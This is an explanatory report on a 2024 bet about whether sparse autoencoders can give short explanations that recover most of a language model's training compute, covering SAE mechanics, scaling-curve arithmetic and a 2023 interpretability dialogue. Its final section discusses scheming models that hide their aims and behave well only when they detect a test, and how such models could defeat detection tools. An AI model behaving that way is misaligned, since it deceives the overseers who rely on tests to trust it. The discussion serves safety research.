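# Could sparse autoencoders yield short explanations that recover most of a model component's training compute?

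## What is the question, and where does it come from?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Since 2023, much of the field has relied on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simpler network that splits the original network's internal numbers into parts, in the hope that a person can name each part.

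In April 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said he would bet against a strong version of that hope. Roughly, he doubted that slightly improved SAEs would let anyone write short explanations that could replace parts of a model. With the explanations substituted in, the model would have to perform like one trained with more than 75% of the original's computing power.

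### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its score is the next-token loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A true next token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 2.30 if the model gave it one tenth. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to lower this average.

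Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's position separately. The MLP multiplies a vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers that go into the second multiplication are its neurons. Heads and MLPs take their input from one running vector per token, the residual stream, and add their output back to it. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that vector has 12,288 entries and passes through 96 layers.

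In this report, a component is any part of the network that a researcher can replace on its own, such as an attention head or an MLP layer. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes an input.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A network is hard to explain neuron by neuron, because the texts on which a neuron is active often have nothing in common. One neuron in a small language model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Bigger units do not solve the problem. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) count attention heads and whole layers as poor units of explanation too.

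The leading account of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in very small networks. They made up data in which each input was a list of properties, most of them absent at any one time, and trained a network to squeeze the list into fewer numbers and then recover it:

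$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

The network used ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It had two dimensions to represent five properties. When each property was present in most inputs, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the properties were rare, it represented more of them, with some overlap. A purely linear network, without ReLU, never did this.

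A network that represents five properties as directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart, shows why rarity matters. If one property is present at strength 1, a reading along either neighbouring direction gives 0.31, although the neighbours are absent. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU removes these false readings. But if two properties are present at strength 1 with an absent one between them, the absent one reads 0.62 and the present ones read 0.19 each. After the same steps, the network detects the absent property and misses both present ones. Superposition therefore helps only if such collisions are rare. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is very unclear what to generalise from toy models to real networks.

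### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose the hypothesis is right. Each activation is then a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list, and the job is to find the list from the activations alone. An SAE is a network that researchers train to do this. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as an encoder followed by a decoder:

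$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(E(x - c) + b)$$

$$\hat{x} = Dz + c$$

Here $x$ is an activation with $d$ entries, recorded at one fixed place in the model. The encoder subtracts a constant vector $c$, multiplies by a matrix $E$ and adds a second constant vector $b$. This gives $n$ scores, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, and the resulting vector $z$ gives the strength of each unit in the dictionary, with zero for inactive units. The decoder multiplies each active unit's strength by that unit's direction, which is a column of the matrix $D$, then sums the results and adds $c$ back to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A feature is a unit of the dictionary, together with the direction it writes and the inputs on which it is active.

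Without a further constraint this would be a pointless exercise, because a network with more units than inputs can simply copy. So the training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

One term is the squared reconstruction error. The other is the sum of all feature strengths, which pushes the SAE to use few features. The number $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. People can often understand the resulting features, but neither term measures whether they can. The labels come afterwards, when a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is active and writes down what those texts have in common.

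Gao and colleagues preferred a variant, TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(E(x - c))$$

The penalty term then drops out and the loss is the reconstruction error alone.

An invented example with three-number activations and four features illustrates both versions. The activation is $x = (3,\ 1.28,\ 1.54)$, and the constants are zero. The encoder scores each feature by multiplying $x$ by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results.

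| Feature's label | Direction | Score | TopK with $k=2$ | Lowest loss with $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Date | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Recipe | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Poem | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.57 | 0 | 0 |

TopK keeps "French text" and "date" and rebuilds the activation from them:

$$\hat{x} = 3.0\,(1,0,0) + 2.0\,(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (3,\ 1.2,\ 1.6)$$

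The reconstruction error is $(0,\ 0.08,\ -0.06)$, with squared length 0.01. The last column of the table gives the strengths that minimise the two-term loss. The penalty removes the faint "recipe" feature but also lowers the strengths of the two features that belong there by 0.1. Gao and colleagues give this shrinking as one reason for dropping the penalty. They also found that TopK rebuilt activations better than the ReLU version at the same number of active features, and that the margin grew with the size of the SAE.

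Interest in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) grew quickly from October 2023, when *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al.) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. By June 2024, Gao and colleagues had trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

### The agenda and the comment beneath it

Between those two papers, on 3 April 2024, Lee Sharkey published a research plan, *Sparsify*, on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical AI safety. Sharkey had co-founded Apollo Research, a London organisation that examines AI models for dangerous behaviour, and was among the first to propose SAEs as an answer to superposition. *Sparsify* (Sharkey, 2024) divides interpretability into three steps: break the network into mathematical parts, describe what the parts mean, and check that the description predicts what the network does.

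The plan's central idea is a trade-off between accuracy and length. A network's weights describe it perfectly, but reading them doesn't help anyone understand it. A useful description has to be accurate and much shorter. Sharkey applies both requirements to the list of mathematical parts and to the words that explain what those parts mean. He thought SAEs were promising for both accuracy and length. The reconstruction term in their loss rewards accuracy, the sparsity penalty limits how many parts are active on any one input, and the features seemed to have single meanings more often than neurons did, so they could be explained in fewer words. He admitted that he had no formal reason to expect sparsity to produce short verbal explanations, except that it appeared to work.

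From there, Sharkey's plan was first to improve SAEs, then to build a "decompiled" copy of the network that computes directly with features. He proposed using transcoders for this copy. These are sparse networks that reproduce a layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs activations at one point. He then wanted to group features into circuits, automate the writing of deeper descriptions, and use the results to test models for safety. He thought a community of researchers could do most of this, and estimated that the early stages would take one to two years.

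Greenblatt objected that the plan seemed to rest on the assumption that SAEs do their job well, which the evidence did not clearly show. He was also unsure that superposition and polysemantic neurons are the right concepts for describing what happens in a network, though he thought they were probably true in part. He used the bet to make his doubt precise. He granted that SAEs were reasonable to explore and very likely improved on earlier methods in some cases, but he questioned how well they work in absolute terms. If he were working on the plan himself, he would be interested in finding a practical task on which SAEs demonstrably did well enough, or in explaining one small part of a realistic model very well, however much labour it took.

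Sharkey conceded that he was not fully convinced SAEs were the final answer, either as the basis of a mathematical description or as the building block of decompiled networks. But he thought they were the best tool available for ambitious work, and that science often gains from pushing an imperfect tool to its limits. He also pointed out that the plan had invited research into something better than sparsity. Judging by this exchange, the two men disagreed less than the word "bet" suggests. Greenblatt said he was not sure they disagreed much about next steps, but he worried that many people believed the field was further along than its results warranted.

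### The terms of the bet

Greenblatt mentioned the bet in parentheses and named no stake, deadline or judge. The proposition he would bet against comes true only if four conditions all hold at once.

Its method is "mild tweaks on SAEs", but he did not say which tweaks count as mild. TopK surely qualifies, since it changes only one function in the design. So does the method in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which lets the number of active features vary from one input to the next. With an average of 32 active features, it reconstructed activations from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, more accurately than TopK and did less damage to the models' predictions. Researchers have produced many such refinements. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, compared them on eight measures, and found that improvements on the usual technical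 scores did not reliably carry over to practical use. Transcoders keep the sparse dictionary but learn a different task, so under a strict reading they might not qualify.

The bet requires "succinct and human understandable explanations". This is much more demanding than a good reconstruction, and Greenblatt said that reconstruction loss was not what he meant. In the example above, the SAE gives the numbers 3.0 and 2.0. An explanation gives the words "French text" and "date", and someone who has only those words and the input text must be able to predict the numbers. An SAE can reconstruct activations very accurately and still explain nothing. In the extreme case, Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely wide SAE could assign a separate feature to every possible activation and reach perfect reconstruction with one feature active at a time, while revealing no structure. The bet's vaguest term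 is "succinct", for which it sets no limit in words or bits.

The explanations must recover more than 75% of training compute. This is measured by replacing the model's real parts with the explanations and comparing the resulting model with one trained normally on a smaller budget.

Finally, the question is about "model components". In the same comment, Greenblatt said that explaining a "tiny sub part of a realistic LLM" would be enough to prove him wrong, even if it took huge amounts of human labour. But a large network has thousands of attention heads, and replacing one of them with nonsense may barely change the network's loss. Greenblatt therefore asked how the model would perform if the same method were applied to all of it, and set his threshold for that hypothetical case.

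Because an explanation must meet all the conditions at once, Greenblatt could win the bet in ways that would be little evidence against SAEs as research tools. An SAE might support excellent explanations that are far too long, or short ones that recover only half the compute. He acknowledged that people have weaker hopes for SAEs than the one he picked, and said those were harder to bet on.

### The wider question

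Sharkey ended his reply by asking whether the problem was with SAEs or with the goal itself, which perhaps no method could achieve. Greenblatt answered that he saw no clear reason to think the goal was impossible but several reasons to think it was very hard, and he considered full success unlikely.

This is the goal of bottom-up interpretability, which matches a network's low-level parts to understandable algorithms and builds up from there. Greenblatt had previously debated its value with Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, and others in a published dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). SAEs are one of several bottom-up methods. If they fall short of 75%, another method may still reach that threshold, in which case Greenblatt still wins his bet.

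The distinction has mattered more since 2024, because some of the researchers involved have changed direction. Sharkey, who is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, is pursuing much the same goal with a different method, parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights, whereas an SAE splits up its activations. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), he traced this work back to his experience with SAEs. Nanda has changed his goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes how his team gave up ambitious reverse engineering for work that it can test on concrete safety problems in today's models.

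## What does it mean to recover a share of training compute?

A patched model has explanations in place of some of its parts. If it predicts text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 40% of the original's computing power, the explanations have recovered 40% of the training compute.

Greenblatt gave this definition only in outline. His comment links to a page with fuller definitions, most likely his 2023 dialogue with Nanda and others, since his comments under *Sparsify* link to it. The dialogue contains no formula, but one of the sceptics describes taking the absolute loss of the explained model and finding where it falls on a curve of loss against training compute. In one experiment listed in the dialogue, researchers would pick SAE features at random, put great effort into explaining them, and measure the training compute explained. The explanations would have to be in real English,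 although they could refer to earlier components or to statistics of the dataset. Random choice matters because researchers who choose their own features will tend to choose easy ones to explain.

### The calculation

The first step is to replace the true activation with one predicted from the explanations. A person or a program sees only the explanations and the input text, and predicts how strongly each feature is active at each token. In the earlier example with three-number activations, the true strengths were 3.0 for "French text" and 2.0 for "date". Someone working from the labels might predict 2.5 and 2.0. The decoder turns those predictions into the activation (2.5, 1.2, 1.6), which replaces the true one, (3, 1.28, 1.54), and the rest of the model runs as usual. The patched model is therefore affected by both the SAE's reconstruction error and the error in the predicted strengths.

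The patched model has an average next-token loss $L'$ on a large sample of text. The original model's loss on the same text, $L$, is almost always lower.

Converting these losses into compute requires a scaling curve. When developers train a series of models with more and more compute $C$, the loss falls smoothly, and a simple formula fits it well:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-a}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text can't be predicted perfectly. $L - E$ is the reducible loss, the part that more training could remove. The constants $A$ and $a$ come from the fit. With $a = 0.15$, doubling the compute lowers the reducible loss by about 10%.

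Let $C$ be the compute used on the original model and $C'$ the compute that would give an ordinary model the loss $L'$. Applying the formula to both models and dividing one result by the other removes $A$:

$$\frac{L - E}{L' - E} = \left(\frac{C'}{C}\right)^{a} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L-E}{L'-E}\right)^{1/a}$$

Because of the exponent $1/a$, this measure heavily penalizes small increases in loss. If $a$ is 0.15, then $1/a$ is about 6.7, and a 1% increase in the reducible loss reduces the recovered compute by more than 6%.

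If a model has $L = 2.0$ and its curve has $E = 1.7$ and $a = 0.15$, its reducible loss is 0.3 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The patched model recovers at least 75% of the compute if its reducible loss is at most $0.3 \times 0.75^{-0.15} = 0.313$ nats, so the loss can rise by about 0.013 nats.

The table compares this with a more common score called loss recovered. Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative, such as zero or its average, which makes the model perform worse. Loss recovered is the share of that lost performance that the explanation restores. In this example, the ablated model has a loss of 7.0.

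| Training compute recovered | Loss after substitution | Rise in loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.005 | 0.005 | 99.9% |
| 75% | 2.013 | 0.013 | 99.7% |
| 50% | 2.033 | 0.033 | 99.3% |
| 25% | 2.069 | 0.069 | 98.6% |
| 10% | 2.124 | 0.124 | 97.5% |
| 1% | 2.299 | 0.299 | 94.0% |

An explanation that recovers 97.5% of the loss recovers only a tenth of the training compute. Gao and colleagues reported about 10% for GPT-4 with an SAE inserted, using the SAE's features themselves rather than verbal explanations of them.

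The permitted rise in loss is also small when converted to probabilities. At a loss of 2.0, the model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of 13.5% over all tokens. That figure falls to 13.4% at the 75% threshold and 12.0% at the 10% level.

### How far the answer depends on the curve

The constants in the example are close to published ones. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the loss to a model's number of parameters $N$ and its number of training tokens $D$:

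$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations. If a developer always chooses the best combination of $N$ and $D$ for the budget, the formula reduces to the simpler curve, with $E = 1.69$ and

$$a = \frac{0.34 \times 0.28}{0.34 + 0.28} \approx 0.154$$

The DeepMind team's main model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The curve gives a reducible loss of 0.24 nats at that budget. An explanation that raises the loss by 0.011 nats recovers 75% of the compute, and one that raises it by 0.10 nats recovers 10%.

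In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed much of the original data from a published plot and refitted the same formula. Their fit gives $E = 1.82$ and $a \approx 0.178$, and reduces the reducible loss at Chinchilla's budget to 0.16 nats. The rise in loss that left 75% of the compute under the first fit leaves 69% under the second, and the rise that left 10% leaves 6%. A result near the threshold could therefore pass under only one fit, but a result of 10% would fail under both.

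Changing one constant at a time in the worked example shows where the sensitivity lies:

| Constants | Share left by a rise of 0.013 nats | Share left by a rise of 0.124 nats |
|---|---|---|
| $E = 1.70$, $a = 0.15$ | 75% | 10% |
| $E = 1.65$, $a = 0.15$ | 78% | 13% |
| $E = 1.75$, $a = 0.15$ | 71% | 7% |
| $E = 1.70$, $a = 0.10$ | 65% | 3% |
| $E = 1.70$, $a = 0.20$ | 81% | 18% |

Nobody can observe $E$ directly, since it is the loss a model would reach with infinite compute. An error in $E$ matters more for better models, because their loss is closer to $E$.

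The formula also assumes that the original model lies on the curve. Many developers train small models on far more text than would minimize loss for the compute used, because small models need less compute to run. Such a model has a higher loss than the curve predicts for its training compute, so dividing $C'$ by the compute actually used would give less than 100% even with no substitution. A fair comparison would use a curve for models trained in the same way, measured on the same text with the same tokenization.

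Comparing with real smaller models avoids some of these problems. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, described a nearly identical measure, the "compute efficiency hit". It is how much less compute someone would need to train a second model to the same loss as the first model with an SAE inserted. He thought it useful but expensive, because it requires facts about both smaller models and the SAE. This is a much bigger obstacle for an outside researcher who studies a single model than for a developer, who will often have trained a series of models already, and whose small models cost little compared with the large one.

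The dialogue contains a version of the test that needs no fitted curve. One participant would be very impressed by a method that could explain arbitrary components of GPT-2 medium well enough that, if it were applied to every component, the model would perform as well as GPT-2 small. GPT-2 is an OpenAI model from 2019, and its medium and small versions have about 355 million and 124 million parameters. If both were trained on the same amount of text, the small one took about 35% of the medium one's compute, so this test is much easier than Greenblatt's 75%. Stefan Heimersheim, who wrote on the subject while at Apollo Research, also favours stating losses as compute or model size. His example is an SAE on a future Claude model that recovers the performance of a much older Claude.

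### From one component to the whole model

Greenblatt's 75% is for a whole model with every part treated the same way, so researchers have to extrapolate from a result for one part.

A model with 25 layers, each containing one block of attention heads and one MLP, has 50 parts. In the worked example, the whole model's loss may rise by 0.013 nats. If the errors add up and every part gets an equal allowance, each substitution may raise the loss by about 0.00026 nats. A single substitution that raised the loss by that amount would recover 99.4% of the model's training compute.

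An explanation of one MLP that raises the loss by 0.013 nats falls far short of the 75% threshold, though it might seem to just reach it. Fifty substitutions of that quality would raise the loss by about 0.66 nats and leave less than 0.1% of the compute.

Equal allowances are crude, because some parts matter much more than others. One could instead divide the allowance in proportion to how much ablating each part increases the loss. Suppose these increases sum to 5.0 nats, and ablating one MLP adds 0.2. That MLP gets 4% of the allowance, or about 0.0005 nats, so its explanation must recover 99.7% of the loss from ablating it. This rule sets the same 99.7% requirement for every part, which is also the figure for the whole model. Greenblatt didn't say how he would divide the allowance, and his choice could decide a close case.

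Adding the errors is itself an assumption. For small errors it is possible to say when it holds. Let $e_i$ be the change that substitution $i$ makes to the model's output scores, suitably scaled. If the original model's probabilities are well calibrated, the rise in loss is roughly proportional to the squared length of the total change:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i e_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert e_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} e_i \cdot e_j$$

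If the errors are unrelated, the last sum averages out to about zero, and the total rise is roughly the sum of the individual rises. If all 50 errors are equal and point in the same direction, the total rise is 2,500 times that of one substitution, or 50 times the additive estimate. Errors that point in opposite directions partly cancel, so the total rise is smaller than the additive estimate.

This calculation leaves out how substitutions affect each other. An error in an early layer changes the input of every later layer and may grow on the way. Two attention heads may also do the same job, so that replacing either one barely raises the loss while replacing both raises it a lot. Interactions can also make the combined damage smaller, because later substitutions can't lose information that an early one has already removed. Researchers can roughly estimate the balance by replacing two parts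 together, then five, then ten, and measuring how fast the loss rises. But they can't run that check with an explanation of only one part, and Greenblatt's hypothetical then relies on an untested extrapolation.

### Variance explained and loss recovered

Most papers on SAEs report other scores, which are cheaper to compute. The one closest to the SAE's own training is variance explained, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Even this has competing definitions. Heimersheim prefers the usual one, in which $\bar{x}$ is the average activation:

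$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Heimersheim found that *SAEBench*, the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, calculated the ratio separately for each activation and then averaged the ratios, which gives more weight to activations close to the mean. Suppose there are two activations, one at a squared distance of 100 from the mean with a squared error of 10, and the other at a squared distance of 1 with a squared error of 0.5. The usual definition gives about 90% of variance explained, while averaging the ratios gives 70%. For the SAEs he checked, the two definitions were roughly proportional, so the choice made little difference to their ranking.

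A high score is also surprisingly easy to get. Heimersheim sorted the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, into 4,096 or 16,384 clusters and reconstructed each activation as the centre of its cluster. This is like an SAE with only one feature active at a time. It explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as standard SAEs with many active features, though less than the better SAEs, which often exceed 90%. He called it a weekend experiment, suspected that the SAEs he compared were weak, and took the result as evidence neither for nor against SAEs. But if plain clustering can explain over 80% of the variance, a score that high is weak evidence that someone has found the parts the model really uses.

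Variance explained also measures an error by its size, regardless of how the model uses the missing information. In the three-number example, the TopK SAE dropped the faint "recipe" feature, which contributed less than 0.1% of the activation's squared length. But a later layer might depend on that feature to predict the word "flour".

Loss recovered does depend on what the model does with the information. With $L_0$ for the loss after ablation, it is

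$$\frac{L_0 - L'}{L_0 - L}$$

However, the score depends on how much the ablation damages the model. Setting activations to zero can do far more damage than setting them to their average, especially in the residual stream, through which all information passes. The substitution that raised the loss from 2.0 to 2.124 and left 10% of the compute scores 97.5% if the ablated loss is 7.0, and 98.8% if a harsher ablation gives a loss of 12.0. If the researcher instead ablates a single MLP whose removal raises the loss by only 0.2 nats, the same rise of 0.124 scores 38%, even though the patched model is equally good in all three cases.

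A poor baseline also gives credit for things that any language model can do. The dialogue gives the example of GPT-2 small, which has covered most of the distance to GPT-4 if the starting point is a model with its activations set to their averages. The LessWrong post *Dmitry's koan* extends this to n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences. It asks whether such a model, which a personal computer can run without any learning, fully explains Llama, a large language model from Meta. In the worked example, an n-gram model with a loss of 4.0 would recover 60% of the loss but, if the curve holds at so little compute, only about a millionth of the training compute.

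Some papers avoid the baseline by reporting only the rise in loss, as *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) does when comparing SAEs and transcoders. This works well for comparing methods on the same model, but it can mislead across models because the same rise corresponds to a greater loss of compute when the reducible loss is smaller. If the reducible loss is 0.3 nats, a rise of 0.124 nats leaves 10% of the compute. For a weaker model with a reducible loss of 1.0 nats and the same exponent, that rise leaves 46%.

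The plain rise in loss, loss recovered and training compute recovered all rank two SAEs at the same place in the same model in the same order, because each is a different scale for the same $L'$. The first two are easier to compute and are good enough for that comparison. Greenblatt asks how much of the model remains unexplained, and the answer depends on the scale.

### When the substitution itself does damage

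All the scores based on loss rest on the assumption that a higher loss means a worse explanation. In the dialogue, the side more hopeful about interpretability questioned this. Any substitution exposes the rest of the model to activations that did not occur in training, and that mismatch could cause some of the lost performance.

One source of mismatch is normalisation. Before a head or an MLP reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard length. Suppose a two-number vector is (3, 4), where one MLP wrote the 4 and the rest of the model wrote the 3. Its length is 5, so after rescaling to length 1 the next layer reads 0.6 from the rest of the model. If a researcher replaces the MLP's output with its average, and that average happens to be zero, the vector becomes (3, 0) and the next layer reads 1.0. The signal from the rest of the model is now two thirds stronger, although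 the researcher didn't touch it. (Real models also subtract an average or apply learned scales, but the effect is the same.)

Other substitutions also have side effects. Replacing an activation with one recorded on a different text can introduce unrelated information from that text. And if one head normally cancels part of another's output, an error in the first head leaves the second head's output uncorrected.

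The sceptics replied that the method might not be to blame, because the explanation might be wrong in an important way. This is partly persuasive. If a head's job includes cancelling another head, an explanation that leaves this out is incomplete, and the loss should be higher as a result. The normalisation effect is harder to count against the explanation, because a prediction with too little variation can disturb every later layer even when it gets the main pattern right. For a similar case, a reader of the dialogue suggested adding random noise in the directions that the explanation doesn't cover, so that the activations vary as much as usual. If the loss then falls, part of the damage came from the unusual scale.

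A more thorough remedy is to leave the substitution in place and train the rest of the model a little further, so that it adapts to the new activations. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did this with SAE reconstructions in Gemma 2 2B, using low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable corrections to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The model had a lower loss with these corrections than with the SAE alone, so retraining can remove at least part of the loss that the substitution usually adds. In the dialogue, the sceptical side accepted in principle that researchers could retrain the rest of the model, or fit a linear function on top of the explanation, but noted that this has difficulties of its own.

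The main difficulty is that the rest of the model can learn to do the missing work during retraining. Suppose retraining lowers the patched model's loss in the worked example from 2.124 to 2.05, which raises the compute recovered from 10% to 36%. If a model with meaningless substitutions reaches 2.06 after the same retraining, it recovers 30% without any explanation, so the real explanations add only six percentage points. A fair test therefore needs this control and should limit retraining to a tiny fraction of the original compute.

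## Why set the bar at most of the training compute?

Some explanations that score very well on other scales fail to meet Greenblatt's threshold. His reasons date from the December 2023 dialogue, in which he and Buck Shlegeris, a colleague at Redwood Research, argued the sceptical side against Neel Nanda. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, moderated and sometimes joined in.

### The gap between two models

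Shlegeris objected that an explanation can score highly on loss recovered without explaining anything about the parts of the model that are smart, because the metric gives so much credit for what weak models can already do. Weak models lack most of the abilities that worry safety researchers. Greenblatt therefore said that the range of performance between GPT-2 small and GPT-4 was, in some sense, all that he and Shlegeris cared about.

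He roughly estimated that if an explanation captured less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement over a simple baseline on web text, the patched model would be no better than GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor. The baseline was a model that predicts each word from its overall frequency, or from the one word before it. He said he should double-check the figures, and elsewhere gave 99% as about the right threshold for large models. An explanation that captured 90% might cover only what GPT-3.5 could already do, which was not the source of the danger. It might also cover some of what was new in GPT-4, but nobody could tell from the percentage.

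Nanda called this a compelling point. He had earlier suggested measuring how much of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 was explained, and Shlegeris had replied that this only rescales the same number. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 4.0, a weak model 2.5 and a strong model 2.0. A patched model with a loss of 2.1 recovers 95% of the improvement from the baseline to the strong model, and 80% of the improvement from the weak model to the strong one. On either scale, someone still has to choose what percentage is enough.

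Training compute helps with that decision because it shows where the patched model falls between one generation and the next. If a developer trains each generation with ten times the compute of the last, an explanation that recovers 10% of the training compute leaves the patched model level with the previous generation. On a logarithmic scale, recovering 32% covers half the distance between the two generations, and recovering 75% covers about 88% of it.

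The figure of 75% does not appear in the dialogue, where the thresholds are shares of performance. The constants of the earlier worked example (a loss of 2.0, $E = 1.7$ and $a = 0.15$) allow a comparison:

| Performance explained | Compute recovered, baseline loss 4.0 | Compute recovered, baseline loss 7.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 98% | 43% | 15% |
| 99% | 65% | 36% |

On these numbers, the bet is somewhat stricter than even the 99% in the dialogue. The argument from the gap between models supports a high bar, but not 75% in particular. An explanation that recovered half the compute would also have to include much that the previous generation of models lacked, at least if the missing performance is spread evenly.

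### What could hide in the remainder

Greenblatt thought a high standard mattered most for detecting scheming, in which a model hides its real aims and behaves well until it has a chance to pursue them. If researchers have explained only some of a model's components, the scheming could be in the others. He said the chance of catching it would depend on how researchers sampled the components and how many showed recognisable signs of it.

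Roger Dearnaley, a commenter, was more hopeful. He argued that if scheming changed at least 1% of a model's circuits, a check of several hundred random circuits should normally find it. If 1% of circuits are affected, the chance of drawing at least one of them in a sample of 300 is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or 95%. But his argument assumes that interpretability is already good enough to tell affected circuits from unaffected ones. If researchers would recognise only one affected circuit in ten, the chance of detection drops to 26%.

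The unexplained remainder may also be useful to the model rather than noise. Nanda gave a neuron that is active on French text as one example of understandable structure. Greenblatt answered that a model may have many such neurons, and they can't all do the same job. Each probably does something more specific, so much of its usefulness to the model comes from how its activation differs from what someone would predict from the label "French". Nanda agreed that there are several French neurons and that some matter far more than others.

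Greenblatt doubted that even a complete explanation would settle the matter. Researchers might turn the whole model into a huge program, with understandable variables that had roughly the expected effects when changed. They could then follow any small piece of it, but the pieces might still interact to produce scheming. For example, one piece might estimate whether a text comes from a test, another might predict which answer a reader would approve of, and a third might choose between two ways of answering. Each piece would sound harmless when described accurately, but together they could make the model behave well only when tested. Greenblatt made an exception for a program with a very clean internal organisation, which he thought very unlikely.

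He concluded that even if the field did well, its evidence would probably shift his odds against scheming by at most a factor of ten. For someone who starts at a 20% chance of scheming, a tenfold shift leaves 2.4%, which would be a valuable reduction but far from a guarantee.

An explanation could also meet the 75% threshold and still miss rare behaviour, which has little effect on average loss. Suppose a model does something dangerous at one token in a million, and an explanation misses it so badly that the loss at those tokens rises by 5 nats. The average loss rises by 0.000005 nats, while the threshold in the worked example allows a rise of 0.013. Nanda was similarly pessimistic about "enumerative safety", the plan to list every feature of a model and show that none is deceptive. He thought it would need a standard of around 99.9%. Shlegeris doubted that any single cut-off exists, and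 expected the evidence for safety to vary with the proportion of features explained.

Finding scheming may be much easier than ruling it out. Greenblatt thought successful interpretability could supply extremely good adversarial examples, meaning inputs that would lead a scheming model to try to take over. Habryka hoped for more immediate evidence, such as neurons associated with murder and deception becoming active when researchers asked the model an innocuous question. They would learn something from this even if they understood little of the model. Shlegeris thought simpler approaches, such as questioning the model, were more promising. Greenblatt preferred a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations with labelled examples. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious first thing to try, though he would trust a suitable SAE feature somewhat more.

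A measure of how much of an ordinary model people have explained is worth having, even if it is only indirectly about safety, because more direct tests are hard to design. Such a test would check whether a method catches models that researchers have deliberately trained to scheme. Shlegeris argued that if the team building those models may use only a few training methods, the models might be much easier to read than real schemers. But a team allowed to do anything can train against the detection method itself and defeat a tool that would have caught a real schemer.

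### Do a few predictions matter more than the average?

Nanda was not convinced that interpretability needed anything like 99%. He expected models to be big stacks of boring heuristics that interact in complicated ways, so a score that high seemed far out of reach. He also suspected that most of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right. He said *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, which studied smaller models, found that larger models differ mainly in predicting more tokens with almost no loss.

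Suppose the stronger of two models has an average loss 0.1 nats lower. It might do slightly better at every token, or it might do equally well at 98% of tokens and raise the probability of the right answer from 0.6% to 90% at the other 2%, an improvement of 5 nats each time. In the second case, an explanation could add an error of 0.1 nats at every token, which would raise the average loss to the weaker model's level, and still keep every one of the large improvements. The compute measure would then understate what the researchers had explained. But another explanation with the same average loss might lose exactly those improvements, and the measure would overstate its value.

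So Nanda's point weakens the inference from average loss, but it doesn't show that existing explanations capture the right things. To find out, researchers would have to score the explanation on the predictions where the stronger model does better. Shlegeris proposed something close to this as a project for Nanda's students. They would choose tasks at which a large model is vastly better than a small one and look for an explanation that closes 80% of the gap.

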